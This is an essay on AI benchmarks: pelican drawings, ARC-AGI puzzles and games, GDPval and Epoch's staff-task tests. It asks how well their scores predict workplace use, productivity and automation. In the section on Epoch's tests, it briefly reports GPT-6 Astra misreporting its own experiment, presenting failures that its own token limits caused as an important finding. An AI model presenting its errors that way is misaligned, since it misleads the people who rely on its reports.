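| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | A bicycle frame of entirely the wrong shape |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | A good bicycle and pelican, with feet on the correct sides of the frame |

In November 2025, Willison still called even the best models' drawings of a pelican riding a bicycle "laughably awful" (*What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, 2025). Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced one that he thought people could use if they needed such a picture.

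More reasoning often improves a drawing, but not always. In July 2025 Willison was surprised that a Qwen model did worse when it reasoned before answering, producing a bird like a grey snowman beside scattered shapes. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew a plain pelican for 4 cents. On a higher reasoning setting, its drawing cost 24 cents and was nearly as good as one from a more expensive Google model. Claude Fable 5.2 drew a good pelican on its second-highest setting, but on the highest it used 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on reasoning and produced no picture.

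A user can find a wasteful or broken setting this way within minutes, whereas an expert needs over an hour to compare finished files for GDPval. Each family of models also has a recognisable drawing style, and Willison has used the prompt to guess the identity of unnamed preview models. Both uses work even if the drawings don't rank models correctly.

### How well the drawings ranked models

In April 2026, Willison compared Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's newest model, with a 21-gigabyte model from Alibaba that ran on his laptop. The small model drew a correctly shaped bicycle frame, but Opus did not, even on a second try at the maximum reasoning setting. Slightly suspicious of the result, he tried one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle, and again preferred the small model's drawing. He very much doubted that the small model was more powerful or useful than Opus, and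 concluded that even the loose connection between a model's pelican drawings and its usefulness no longer held.

In April, Willison wrote that this connection had mostly held until that day. In July, however, he said that it had held for the first year, which ended in October 2025. By July, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was drawing better pelicans than Claude Fable 5, although he didn't think GLM-5.2 was in the same class as Fable.

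The evidence for the connection is Willison's impression, not a calculated correlation. Google's three Gemini 4 models from November 2026 allow a small check. Willison preferred Carbon's pelicans to Neon's, and Neon's to Hydrogen's. Artificial Analysis' index, which combines many benchmarks, gave Carbon 60 points, Neon 61 and Hydrogen 54. Hydrogen came last in both rankings, but Willison put Carbon first, while the index put Neon first by one point. The prompt seems to detect large differences between models but not small ones.

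Chance explains part of this, because Willison usually shows one drawing per model and setting. Suppose two models' drawings vary equally in quality from one attempt to the next, and one model is better on average by half a standard deviation of that variation. If quality follows a normal distribution, the better model wins a comparison of single drawings only about 64% of the time, and a comparison of ten-drawing averages about 87% of the time. In 2024 many models could barely draw a bird, so one drawing was often enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but the best models are now much closer in quality.

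### Nobody needs the drawings

The fact that nobody needs a picture of a pelican on a bicycle doesn't by itself make the prompt a bad test, just as an eye chart isn't a bad test because nobody needs to read its letters. A more serious objection is that a strange question can seem revealing just because it is strange, as job interviews have shown. Technology companies used to ask applicants how they would move Mount Fuji, or how many golf balls would fit into an aeroplane, and defended these questions as tests of creative thinking. In 2013 Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of personnel, told *The New York Times* that such brainteasers didn't predict anything.

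But Google's brainteasers failed because they did not predict performance, not because they lacked a practical use. Usefulness also can't explain when the pelican test worked. The drawings were useless in 2024, when they seemed to track the quality of models, and had become good enough to use by the time they stopped tracking it.

A better explanation is that the abilities that separate good models have changed. The pelican prompt requires one answer, while developers now compete over agents that use tools for hours. In response, Willison now asks agents to use real map data to animate the city of Yonkers standing up as a giant robot and stomping around New York. In his opinion, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon did this better than GPT-6.2 Astra, even though Astra draws an excellent pelican. No client would pay for this animation either, but making it requires finding data, writing a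 larger program and combining the parts.

### Did developers train for the prompt?

Another possible reason for the break is that developers trained their models to draw pelicans. Willison has argued that they would get caught, because if a model drew an excellent pelican, he would test it with other creatures and vehicles. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, also denied that the company tries to improve its models' SVG art. Some users have posted examples of models that drew the pelican well and a similar scene badly, but one or two drawings aren't enough to tell training from luck.

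Castillo tested the suspicion systematically in July 2026. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models from different developers drew each of the 48 combinations three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model that can view images, rated each drawing's animal, vehicle and coherence of action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

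The famous combination came 42nd out of 48. Pelicans ranked sixth among the eight animals and bicycles fifth among the six vehicles. This is weak evidence against special training, because pelicans and bicycles may be so hard to draw that even a trained model does badly. Castillo therefore fitted a statistical model that separates several influences on a score:

score = model's overall level + difficulty of the combination + pelican bonus + bicycle bonus + bonus for the exact prompt + chance

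The bonuses are differences from the average developer. Suppose a model scores 4.0 on the pelican riding a bicycle, where the average is 3.4. If it is 0.3 points better than average at everything, and has bonuses of 0.1 for pelicans and 0.1 for bicycles, then the remaining 0.1 is its bonus for the exact prompt. A developer who had trained only on Willison's prompt should have a large bonus for the exact prompt.

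None of the seven models had a statistically significant bonus for the exact prompt. GLM-5.2 had the largest, at 0.35 points, but a bonus at least that far from zero would occur about 12% of the time by chance. The pelican bonuses were all between −0.11 and 0.14. Gemini 3.5 Flash's bicycle bonus of 0.27 was the only one of the 21 estimates to pass the usual 5% threshold. If the 21 tests were independent and no model had a real bonus, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%.

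Castillo also checked whether models had memorised a particular picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination was as consistent in direction. But 81% of all the bicycle drawings and 78% of all the pelican drawings faced right, as did 20 of the 21 pelicans on scooters. Other scenes were just as repetitive. For example, every drawing of a flamingo on a boat included a sun.

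The experiment makes it unlikely that any of these seven developers gained a very large advantage from training on the exact prompt. It could easily have missed a smaller advantage, since the 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.6 points in each direction on average. Halving the intervals would take about four times as many drawings and cost roughly $320 instead of $80.

It also could not detect training that all seven developers did equally. Every model would then draw the pelican on a bicycle better, and the statistical model would attribute the improvement to the combination being easier to draw. The low ranking of 42nd makes this less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

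Using a single AI judge is less of a problem than it may seem. If Luna gave higher ratings to the style of GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from its own family, Terra's scores would rise for all 48 combinations and the bonuses would not change. Random ratings would be worse, because they would hide a real advantage. Castillo did not test how consistent Luna was, but Luna's ratings did reflect some differences between drawings. It gave 20% of the planes a vehicle rating of 1 or 2, and none of the boats. When asked for a plane, models had often drawn the animal standing on a flat surface, which is another meaning of the word.

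Training on SVG drawings in general is the most likely form of preparation, and the experiment can't detect it. A model trained on hundreds of animals and vehicles would improve at all 48 combinations, and its results would look the same as those of a model that was simply good. Google is the only developer Willison knows of whose staff have invested in SVG specifically. When Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, its chief scientist Jeff Dean posted a video that included a cycling pelican, a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe driving a tiny car.

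Such training isn't cheating if someone wants to know how well a model draws in code, because the model does draw better. But it misleads someone who takes the pelican as a sign of general capability, since the score rises without a matching improvement elsewhere. Willison's backup prompts, such as a flamingo on a unicycle, can expose training for one picture but not broad training in drawing animals on vehicles.

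Willison has also tried scenes less similar to the pelican prompt, such as an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars. He gave that one to Claude Haiku 5.5 because the model's reasoning about the pelican prompt began by calling it a classic test (Willison, 2026, *Claude Haiku 5.5*). Recognising the test doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for it, since the prompt is all over the internet. Willison (2025) also described a collection by Tom Gally, who gave nine leading models 30 prompts for creatures or objects doing unlikely things.

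### Puzzles that should be new to everyone

The AI researcher François Chollet wanted a test that developers could not pass just by training for it. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), he argued that skill at a particular task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can buy it with enough training data or by building in knowledge of the task. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without the details of his formula, a system's efficiency on a task depends on

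difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

where the top line is greater when the task differs more from what the system already knows. He averages this over many tasks.

Suppose two models learn to solve 90% of a certain kind of tax problem, one from ten examples and the other from a million. A professional-task benchmark would give them the same score, and an accounting firm might not care about the difference. Chollet would call the first model far more intelligent, and the firm would have reason to agree when the tax law changed, because that model could probably learn the new rules from fewer examples.

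With the paper, he published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Their rules vary, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much.

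Language models did badly on the puzzles for five years, even after they began to pass professional exams. Then, in December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% within the official cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing. This was early evidence that reasoning models could work out unfamiliar rules. Exam scores had not provided such evidence, because a model might have seen similar questions before. The results also meant that the puzzles would soon be too easy.

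A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025 and was largely solved in less than two years. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. Entries must run offline, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The limit fits Chollet's interest in efficiency because it prevents teams from making up for poor ideas with enormous amounts of computing. But the entries are purpose-built systems, so their scores are weak evidence of whether a general-purpose model could do a job.

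### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without rules or a stated goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation that runs the benchmark, it tests four parts of acting independently:

- exploring in order to get information
- building a model of how the game works
- working out what the goal is
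- planning a route to the goal and correcting it along the way

The first scores were very low, at 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts and the models' reasoning. Models sometimes dropped a correct idea or kept a wrong one. They also correctly identified an action's local effect but misunderstood how it fit into the whole game. For example, a player might notice that a switch turns a tile and wrongly conclude that the aim is to turn every tile.

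By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached a win-or-tie rate of 74% on GDPval. GDPval specifies what the model should produce and supplies the material, so it could not have revealed a weakness at working out what the task is. ARC-AGI-3 could reveal that weakness, though its low scores also had another cause.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company investigated the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. The official harness, the software that runs the model during the test, did not keep the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI's own harness kept it and condensed old material to save space. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with OpenAI's harness. The model's apparent inability to learn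 was partly due to the official harness discarding its earlier reasoning.

The harness mattered just as much in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The title overstates the harness's role, because even with the standard harness Astra scored far above GPT-5.5's 0.43%. Changes to the test may explain some of that increase, but probably not most of it.

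Which of Astra's two scores is better depends on the claim being made. A common harness makes it easier to compare models from different developers. The developer's own harness may be closer to what customers use, but the developer could also have adapted it to the benchmark, so someone should check whether it helps as much on other unfamiliar tasks. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special setup. With that setup, the benchmark can no longer separate the best models, less than a year after its launch, though it remains informative for cheaper systems. Faisal gives 72.56% as the winning score in the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition.

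Commercial video games test whether a model can pursue a goal and remember what has happened over thousands of actions. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported that the model had defeated three gym leaders in *Pokémon Red*, whereas the older Claude 3 Sonnet had failed to leave the house where the story begins. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* that May, with the help of software an independent programmer had built around it. Most professional-task benchmarks of 2025 ended once the model delivered a single piece of work, so they could not show where a model lost track.

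But these Pokémon games are decades old, and the internet is full of guides to them. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake, before it scored low on ARC-AGI-3. The harness's limited memory explains some of this contrast, and knowledge of Pokémon probably explains some of the rest. Finishing the game is therefore better evidence of persistence than of the ability to learn a new environment. Once several models can finish it, completion no longer distinguishes them, though testers can still compare how many actions each one needs.

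## Whether test scores predict use, productivity and automation

Finishing a Pokémon game and preparing a good price quote are both test results. Treating them as signs of economic effects requires evidence that models with higher scores are used more, speed up work more, or can take over more tasks completely. These outcomes are harder to measure than test scores, and much of the evidence comes from small studies.

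### Growth in business use

OpenAI published the most direct comparison on 2 December 2026. Its economists studied users of its business plans, ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise, as the company released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests to frontier models per active user grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, while total requests per active user grew 1.4-fold, so frontier models' share of requests rose about 2.5-fold.

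The economists then checked whether use grew fastest where the models had improved most. For each of 19 departments, they compared GPT-5.6's gain on GDPval with the proportional growth in frontier models' share of use. The correlation was 0.34, so differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% (0.34²) of the variation in growth between departments.

With only 19 departments, even this figure is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate an interval for a correlation r is to convert it first:

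z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

A correlation of 0.34 converts to a z of 0.354. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.25 for 19 departments, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.136 to 0.844. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69. The data are compatible with a strong relationship and with none. At this strength of correlation, OpenAI would have needed about 34 departments for the interval to exclude zero.

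The true relationship could also be stronger than 0.34, because random error in either measurement weakens a correlation. GDPval has only 30 tasks per occupation, and the difference between two models' scores contains the errors of both. If half of the variation in measured GDPval gains and 80% of the variation in measured usage growth were real rather than noise, the correlation between the true quantities would be 0.34 / √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.54. A company choosing where to introduce a new model would still have to rely on the noisy scores.

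The study concludes that benchmarks may help to forecast use but leave out other influences on it. The economists found a pattern in past data. A stricter test would be to predict each department's growth before the next model's release and compare the prediction with the result.

### Why use is an imperfect outcome

A department may use a new model more because the model does better work, or because the firm has raised a spending limit or made the model the default. Users may also send more requests when bad answers make them try again. OpenAI's data cannot show whether a department that used OpenAI's models less had lost interest in AI or switched to Claude.

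Measuring proportional growth favours departments that start from a low level. A department that raises frontier models' share of its requests from 2% to 4% doubles that share. Going from 20% to 30% raises the share by only half, although the increase is five times as large in percentage points.

More use also doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which many people now use for work other than coding. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output, measured in tokens, as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as much. It's very unlikely that the legal staff completed 13 times as much legal work. Agents write long intermediate steps, and a user can run several at once and discard most of what they produce.

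A more informative figure in the same study is the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that, by the study's estimate, would take an experienced person more than eight hours. That share grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, so people are evidently willing to try AI on larger tasks. But a request shows only what the user hoped for, and someone would have to check the result to know whether it was good enough.

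### A score of 65% on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI graded models' work to test whether they could do its staff's jobs. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use software as employees do, and the graders held their work to the same standards as a colleague's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

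Epoch would have rejected any of this work or asked for revisions if an employee had submitted it, even though 65% is often a passing score in an exam. Someone still has to find and fix the faults, and finding them may require as much expertise as doing the task.

The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier items and missed the hard ones. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who trusted the write-up.

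In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Models generally did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

Models passed one task so consistently that Hong and her co-authors removed it from the test. Fable 5.1 can make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. The 65% average therefore leaves out the clearest success. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average could stay the same for years while AI takes over more of the organisation's work. The number of tasks removed would then be the better measure of automation.

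In February, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to automate his own tasks, and AI failed at all of them. Claude Opus 4.5's article about a dataset looked fine at first, but he found so many problems with its style and accuracy that he would rather have started again. An AI browser had trouble with the footnotes when copying an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website. He also made predictions about this work that are easy to check, which few benchmarks provide. According to Epoch AI, he gave AI a 5% chance of being able to write a publishable article of this kind by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by about late 2028 or early 2029. He gave it a 10% chance of being able to copy an article to the website by the end of 2026.

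Epoch repeated the staff test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for employees. The index may still be a good guide to which model does this work best. In October, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index and had one of the two best scores on the staff's tasks.

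Epoch's tasks come from one research organisation with its own house style, and another employer might have accepted the cluttered chart. In a much broader MIT study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), workers judged AI's performance on more than 3,000 tasks, so the results depend less on one employer's taste. Fortune (2026) reports that models in late 2025 reached a quality score of 7 (minimally sufficient work) on about 65% of tasks. This is a share of whole tasks, whereas Epoch's 65% is a share of rubric items. The chance of reaching 9 (superior work) never exceeded 50%. Whether such models can automate a task depends on the standard the employer needs. Minimally sufficient notes of an internal meeting can save time, but a contract may need to meet a higher standard because flaws in it could lead to a lawsuit.

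### Experiments on people at work

Most workers who use AI do not hand whole tasks over to it. Researchers can test whether it makes these workers more productive by randomly choosing who may use it, or for which tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran such a trial in 2025, and the results surprised nearly everyone, including the participants.

"Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards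 they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval, about 2% to 39% longer).

Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve more than 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which also come from real open-source projects. METR later explored the difference by testing an agent using the same model on 18 tasks from the trial. The agent's code passed the projects' automated tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without changes. The code often lacked documentation, had too few tests of its own or did not meet the project's standards. Automated tests check whether code works, but maintainers also care whether others can read and change it.

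Brand and Burnham compare three tests of office work (GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents) to SWE-bench Verified, because each covers a narrow slice of the relevant jobs.

METR's follow-up suggests that AI has since become more helpful to programmers, but it could not measure the change well. METR began this larger trial in August 2025, and the first results, published in February 2026, cover 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among programmers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

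METR considers these estimates unreliable because some programmers avoided working without AI, which the trial required for half of their tasks. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial underestimates its benefit. The programmers' reluctance suggests that AI had become more useful, but the first trial had shown that programmers can be wrong about how much time AI saves them.

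Other trials found gains with older models. In "The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work", Cui and colleagues combined experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Access to GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant that mainly suggested the next lines of code, raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, though the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Less experienced programmers benefited more. A weaker tool seems to have helped these programmers, while a stronger one slowed METR's experts. The studies measured different outcomes, but they suggest that a model's benchmark score poorly predicts its effect unless one also knows who will use it and what they could do without it.

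The effect of AI also depends on the task. In "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a set of 18 tasks, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better results than those without it. The researchers also chose a similar-looking business problem on which they expected GPT-4 to mislead people. On this problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. An average score over both kinds of task would have hidden that AI made results worse on one of them.

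### Better models and faster workers

All of these trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. To find out whether a higher score predicts a greater benefit, researchers have to give people models of different quality. The economist Ali Merali did this in two experiments.

In "Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity" (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with help from 13 models trained with different amounts of computing power. For every tenfold increase in computing power, translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and they earned 16.1% more per minute, including bonuses for quality.

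"Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts" (2025) extended the method to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in AI models reduced the time for a task by about 8%. Merali attributes 56% of the gain to more computing power and the rest to better training methods. The gains were larger for analysis and writing than for tasks in which the model had to operate software. If the trend continued for three years, a task would take 78% of its original time (0.92³). That 22% saving would be noticeable in an office, but many benchmarks go from very low scores to saturation in less than three years.

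Merali's results are the best evidence that general improvements in models help the people who use them. They also support the case for tests unrelated to work, since the computing power used to train a model is not a professional skill but still predicted how quickly professionals worked. But more training raises scores on both professional tasks and puzzles, so the experiments don't show which kind of score predicts productivity better. The experiments also used fairly short, self-contained tasks, which have some of the same gaps as GDPval.

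### Why high scores and small economic effects can coexist

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI's effects on American productivity growth and the labour market still appear small. The paper is based mostly on analysis from June 2026. Productivity growth had recently picked up, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues think the causes predate the spread of generative AI. In October, the chief economist of the asset manager Apollo wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026).

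Test scores can be poor predictors of economic effects partly because researchers designed many benchmarks to compare models cheaply, not to forecast those effects. In 2016, few people working on language models thought of them as capable of paid work, so simple tasks with easily checked answers were good enough. Models then improved faster than expected and did well on these tests before they could do much of the work that people later associated with the scores.

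For newer benchmarks of professional work, which this explanation doesn't cover, reliability is part of the answer. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it finishes the job without a mistake 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, it does so 90% of the time. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of only four points, while the share of jobs with mistakes fell from 40% to 10%. Economic effects may therefore arrive late and then grow quickly, as Hong and her co-authors expect when models reach Epoch's standard on more tasks. A model that can recognise and fix its own mistakes would do better than this calculation suggests.

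Until models are reliable, people have to check their work. On GDPval, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as professionals, but after counting the time needed to check and redo its work, the saving was about 11% of the professional's time. Checking takes less time when errors are obvious, such as a broken formula that produces an error message, than when they look plausible, such as a figure from the wrong year.

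Even perfect work on the tasks in a benchmark may speed up a job only moderately. If AI makes a share s of the job k times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The analysts, consultants and lawyers surveyed for APEX-Agents spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs. If AI doubled their speed at these and changed nothing else, they would get about 31% more done. Even if the core activities took no time, they would get only 89% more done, because meetings and administration would take as long as before.

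To go beyond this limit, firms have to reorganise the work. The economic historian Paul David described a precedent in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). When American factories first adopted electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines. The large gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the factory to suit the flow of materials. Similarly, a law firm that uses AI to draft the same memos in the same sequence may save less than one that redesigns how it handles a case. Redesigning also takes money and time, which can make a firm look less productive at first.

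Adoption reduces the total effect further. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI either lightly or not at all, although adoption is growing rapidly. Suppose that AI can help with tasks that make up 20% of an economy's labour costs, that firms use it for a quarter of this work, and that it saves a quarter of the cost where they do. The total saving is

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.25%

of labour costs. If that happened over five years, it would add about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons, so economists could easily miss the effect.

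### Slow adoption or misleading tests

Companies that already use AI intensively can help show whether the small national figures are due to slow adoption or to misleading tests. If slow adoption is the whole explanation, AI should perform about as well in these companies as its test scores predict.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark scores do not predict how well models perform in real work. He compares task horizons, a measure associated with METR. A model's horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. At a success rate of 80%, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly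 between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted.

Slow adoption cannot explain this gap, since Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex. The factors of 33 and 41 are less certain than they look, because Naam's comparison converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into estimated horizons, which adds error. A company's researchers may also choose different tasks and judge success differently from a benchmark's designers. But an error in the conversion would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 33. Most likely, real work is much harder for models than test tasks of the same length, and slow adoption further reduces the effect on the economy.

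That would mean the scores don't extrapolate from the test to the job, but they could still be useful for comparing models. If real work reduced every model's horizon by the same factor, the benchmark would still rank the models correctly. Checking whether it does would require outcomes on real work for many models.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a professional-task benchmark with a non-work test as predictors of the same outcome. The analyses that come closest predict scores on GDPval, which is itself a test. As a result, nobody yet has good evidence that either kind of test is better at predicting productivity or automation.

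Adding a puzzle to OpenAI's study of 19 departments would not settle the matter. A puzzle gives each model only one score, so it cannot explain why use grew faster in some departments than in others. GDPval can, because it has separate scores for different occupations. Those scores help a manager who has already chosen a model decide where to introduce it. But a manager choosing between models needs to know which score best predicts how they will differ at work.

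A suitable experiment would resemble Merali's. Researchers would assign models at random to workers in several occupations and measure how long each task took, including checking, and whether a client accepted the result. Some tasks should go to the models alone, to measure automation as well as assistance. Before seeing these outcomes, the researchers would test every model on a set of professional tasks and a set of puzzles or drawings. A few details would decide whether the comparison was fair:

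- Both sets need fresh tasks, so that developers cannot have trained on them.
- Both should cost about the same to run, because a longer test gives a more precise score whatever its tasks are.
- Many of the models should come from the same few months, or both tests may seem to predict productivity only because newer models are better at everything.
- The researchers should check the predictions on occupations that the professional tasks do not cover, where a general test might do better.

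The important figure is how much predictive power each test adds to the other. Suppose that professional tasks correlate at 0.50 with time saved, puzzles correlate with it at 0.40, and the two tests correlate with each other at 0.80. The formula for combining two hiring tests gives R² = 0.25, so together they explain 25% of the variation in time saved, the same as the professional tasks alone. The puzzles would be a usable substitute if professional tasks were too expensive, but running both would not improve the prediction. If the two tests correlated at only 0.50, adding the puzzles would raise the variation explained slightly, to 28%.

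Such an experiment would need roughly 240 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between correlations of 0.50 and 0.40 in this example. That is far more than anyone is likely to test with paid professionals. If the correlations were 0.60 and 0.30, about 30 models would be enough. Merali used 13 in each experiment, so a comparison of that size would probably miss even the larger difference.

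## How the choice of test affects AI development and safety evaluation

AI developers use existing tests to decide which scores to improve, because they can't wait for an experiment with 240 models. Their choice of tests influences what models become good at. It also matters for safety, because some of the abilities and tendencies that make a model dangerous have no market value.

### How a benchmark becomes a target

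A benchmark can affect a model even if no one trains on its questions. During development, engineers watch the scores that the company will publish at launch and keep the version that does best. This selection alone inflates the score. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average.

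Developers often use reinforcement learning to train a model for a type of task. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the approaches that earned high marks more likely. This requires many tasks that can be marked reliably, which companies such as Mercor supply. OpenAI has done experimental training for GDPval and has used LifeVal to guide improvements. Both cases involve useful tasks, but neither shows how much of the gain carried over to other work.

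Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly reflect programming and mathematics. Developers had set out to improve their models in both areas, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because programs can check the answers. Progress had not sped up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without external tools. Recent training had not focused on solving problems this way. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the pattern fits the idea that models improve fastest at tasks that developers can grade automatically.

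Professional tasks have an advantage as tests that does not depend on their validity. A developer who trains a model to make spreadsheets gets one that makes better spreadsheets, which people can use even if the score overstates the model's general ability. Training a model to draw pelicans may improve little else. But developers may neglect work that popular tests leave out, such as management and law. Messick would have counted that neglect against the validity of a benchmark that was too narrow.

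When a ranking combines several tests, the choice of tests and weights also gives developers a target. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points each on its Intelligence Index (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later, it replaced or upgraded several of the tests, and the two models scored 50 and 57 respectively (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A company that wanted to lead the new ranking had reason to change its priorities, even though its customers' needs were the same.

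### Who builds the tests and who pays

AI developers, and companies that sell products or data in the same market, have built many of the best-known benchmarks of professional work.

| Builder | Benchmark | What the builder sells |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GDPval | AI models |
| Google DeepMind | Multimodal Knowledge Agent | AI models |
| Cognition | FrontierCode | Coding agents |
| Surge AI | GDP.pdf | Training data |
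| Mercor | APEX-Agents | Training data and tests written by professionals |

IBM and Nvidia are among the partners in a similar project for computer security, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in September.

A model developer benefits from a test on which its own models do well, whereas a company that sells training data, like Mercor, benefits from one on which every model does badly. Still, in the first results from OpenAI's GDPval test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 beat OpenAI's own GPT-5.

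Cost makes it hard for universities to compete. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had cost about $100,000. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would now require 3,200 hours of work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars.

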